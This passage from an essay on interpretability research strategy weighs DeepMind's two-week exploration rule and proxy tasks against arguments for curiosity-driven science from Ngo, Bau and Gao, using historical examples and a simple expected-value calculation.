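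On tasks where researchers already knew the concept, the tests of SAEs gave a clearer result than that, so most groups were probably right to stop using SAEs for those tasks. But bad labels caused part of the SAEs' failure at steering, and we know this only because some researchers kept working on SAEs.

### What rules have interpretability researchers proposed?

For individual projects, Google DeepMind recommends that researchers start where they are likely to find something interesting, such as in models that reason at length, and then follow their curiosity for a fixed period. The team aims for two weeks. It also recommends that researchers ask every few days what the main idea is and whether they are stuck on something unimportant.

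If researchers haven't found a proxy task by the end of the exploration period, they should move on or set at most one more limited period. After several rounds without a confirmed insight, they should consider switching to projects that start from a task. Nanda explains that most research directions lead nowhere, so researchers need a way to "fail fast".

This is reasonable when there are many directions to try and the chance of success in each falls quickly. But the rule applies to a single project, and a field can explore for decades through a series of two-week projects. Ampère's three weeks in September 1820 would have fit within the limit and one extension. Faraday could have passed a check soon after he began, by demonstrating rotation. It is less clear how he could have justified the later months he spent on classification, which Steinle considers more important.

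DeepMind describes the rule more loosely in an appendix. Researchers can check in after two weeks and continue if they still have ideas or see signs of progress, as long as they do so deliberately. They can also stay with a hard problem and try a new approach every two weeks. Work with slower feedback, such as designing new kinds of network, needs longer periods.

The DeepMind team also makes an exception for Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic, whose members are often among the first to study a new model's internals and have access to private training data. They are likely to find something, so they have less need to stop early. The team also credits them with unusually good judgement about which leads to pursue, and doesn't expect many readers to qualify for the exception.

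One commenter suggested also letting researchers continue without a proxy task if they can explain why one is hard to find and why the work is still worth doing. Someone replied that this seemed reasonable but was a high bar.

The check at the end has its own problems. In the blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh argues that when people judge research on both understanding and a task score, the score comes to dominate their judgment. Interpretability methods also have to beat simpler methods that don't require the extra work of examining a model's internals. Yogesh's example is the natural language autoencoders that Anthropic presented in May 2026, which turn a model's activations into text. Anthropic warned that the text may describe things that aren't in the activations. Such a tool could improve a score without telling us how the model works.

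Yogesh offers an argument and one example, but no evidence that scores usually take over. A proxy task can also be a prediction, which can test understanding directly. The problem is more serious when researchers propose a new method, because the team then expects them to compare it with simpler ones.

### Does planning for impact prevent major discoveries?

The strongest objection in the discussion of the DeepMind post came from Richard Ngo, the AI safety researcher who gave the example of Newton and Darwin. He opposed choosing projects by expected impact or the researcher's comparative advantage, arguing that major discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity.

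Ngo later distinguished engineering approaches to AI safety from scientific ones. He thinks a scientific approach could reveal something fundamental about intelligence, and that we would know in advance that it was going to work. He considers ambitious interpretability scientific. Pragmatic interpretability aims at engineering, but he worries that in practice it will mostly produce evidence for persuading politicians and company leaders. For example, a method that stops models from recognising tests could help developers fix a model, or it could only help them show that the model has a problem.

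Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from small steps, and that work such as monitoring a model's written reasoning could prevent a catastrophe. He added that Ngo's "engineering" includes much of what most people call science. Ngo answered that he doesn't think we need to understand intelligence deeply to survive. He prefers principled work because he is more confident that it helps, whereas he thinks engineering relies on luck. Shah accepts that any piece of work could backfire but expects engineering approaches to reduce risk substantially overall. So they mainly disagree about whether many modest improvements add up to a substantial reduction in risk.

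Another commenter noted that curiosity also drove much of the progress that made AI dangerous. Ngo replied that early AI researchers were trying to understand thinking, and that deep learning researchers set that goal aside for clearer measures of success. He admitted that he had not checked part of this history.

Newton and Darwin are weak evidence for Ngo's claim, because they are famous because they succeeded. To judge how well curiosity works, we would also need to count the curious people who found nothing. But Ngo is right that a researcher often can't say beforehand what a discovery would be worth. In the stopping example, p and m are then unknown, which is not a reason to treat a project as worthless.

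DeepMind concedes that basic science may have "heavier tails", meaning rarer but much larger successes. Its members disagree about how much weight to give this. In the stopping example, the amount of exploration justified depends only on the product p(m − 1), so a 1 in 1,000 chance of m = 401 justifies as much as a 1 in 10 chance of m = 5. But a team that explores for seven months at the 1 in 1,000 odds has less than a 1 per cent chance of finding anything. If a hundred such teams work independently, there is about a 50 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. A small team therefore has good reason to avoid this kind of bet even when the field as a whole should make it.

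*In Defense of Curiosity*, by the interpretability researcher David Bau (2025), answers the DeepMind post with the history of the telescope. By 1600, Venetian glassmakers were putting their craft to practical use by making spectacles. In 1609 Galileo ground lenses from their glass and showed the Venetian senators distant ships through his telescope, and they doubled his salary. He then pointed it at the sky, for no practical reason, and found moons orbiting Jupiter.

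A commenter objected that Galileo wasn't idly curious, because he hoped to learn something about the great debates of his time. Bau agreed and edited his text. Galileo could have met a two-week limit, since he needed only about a week in January 1610 to work out that the lights near Jupiter were moons. Having to show the Senate a use for them would have been a bigger obstacle.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, calls open-ended exploration "disproportionately effective at producing breakthroughs", but also thinks a field needs good feedback, which he argues ambitious work has. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen neurons and small parts of attention heads, although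 in networks trained to be easier to understand.

A commenter welcomed OpenAI and Google DeepMind taking complementary approaches. DeepMind also wants some researchers to pursue basic science, so the camps disagree mainly about how many people should do each kind of work. The stopping example suggests that teams with secure funding for several years can explore more easily than teams preparing a model for release, and that the first people to study a new model have a better chance of finding something.

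It is harder to say how many explorers the field needs. DeepMind finds it "pretty hard to tell" whether ambitious reverse engineering is overcrowded. In Kitcher's example, whether the next chemist should adopt a method depends on how many chemists already use it.
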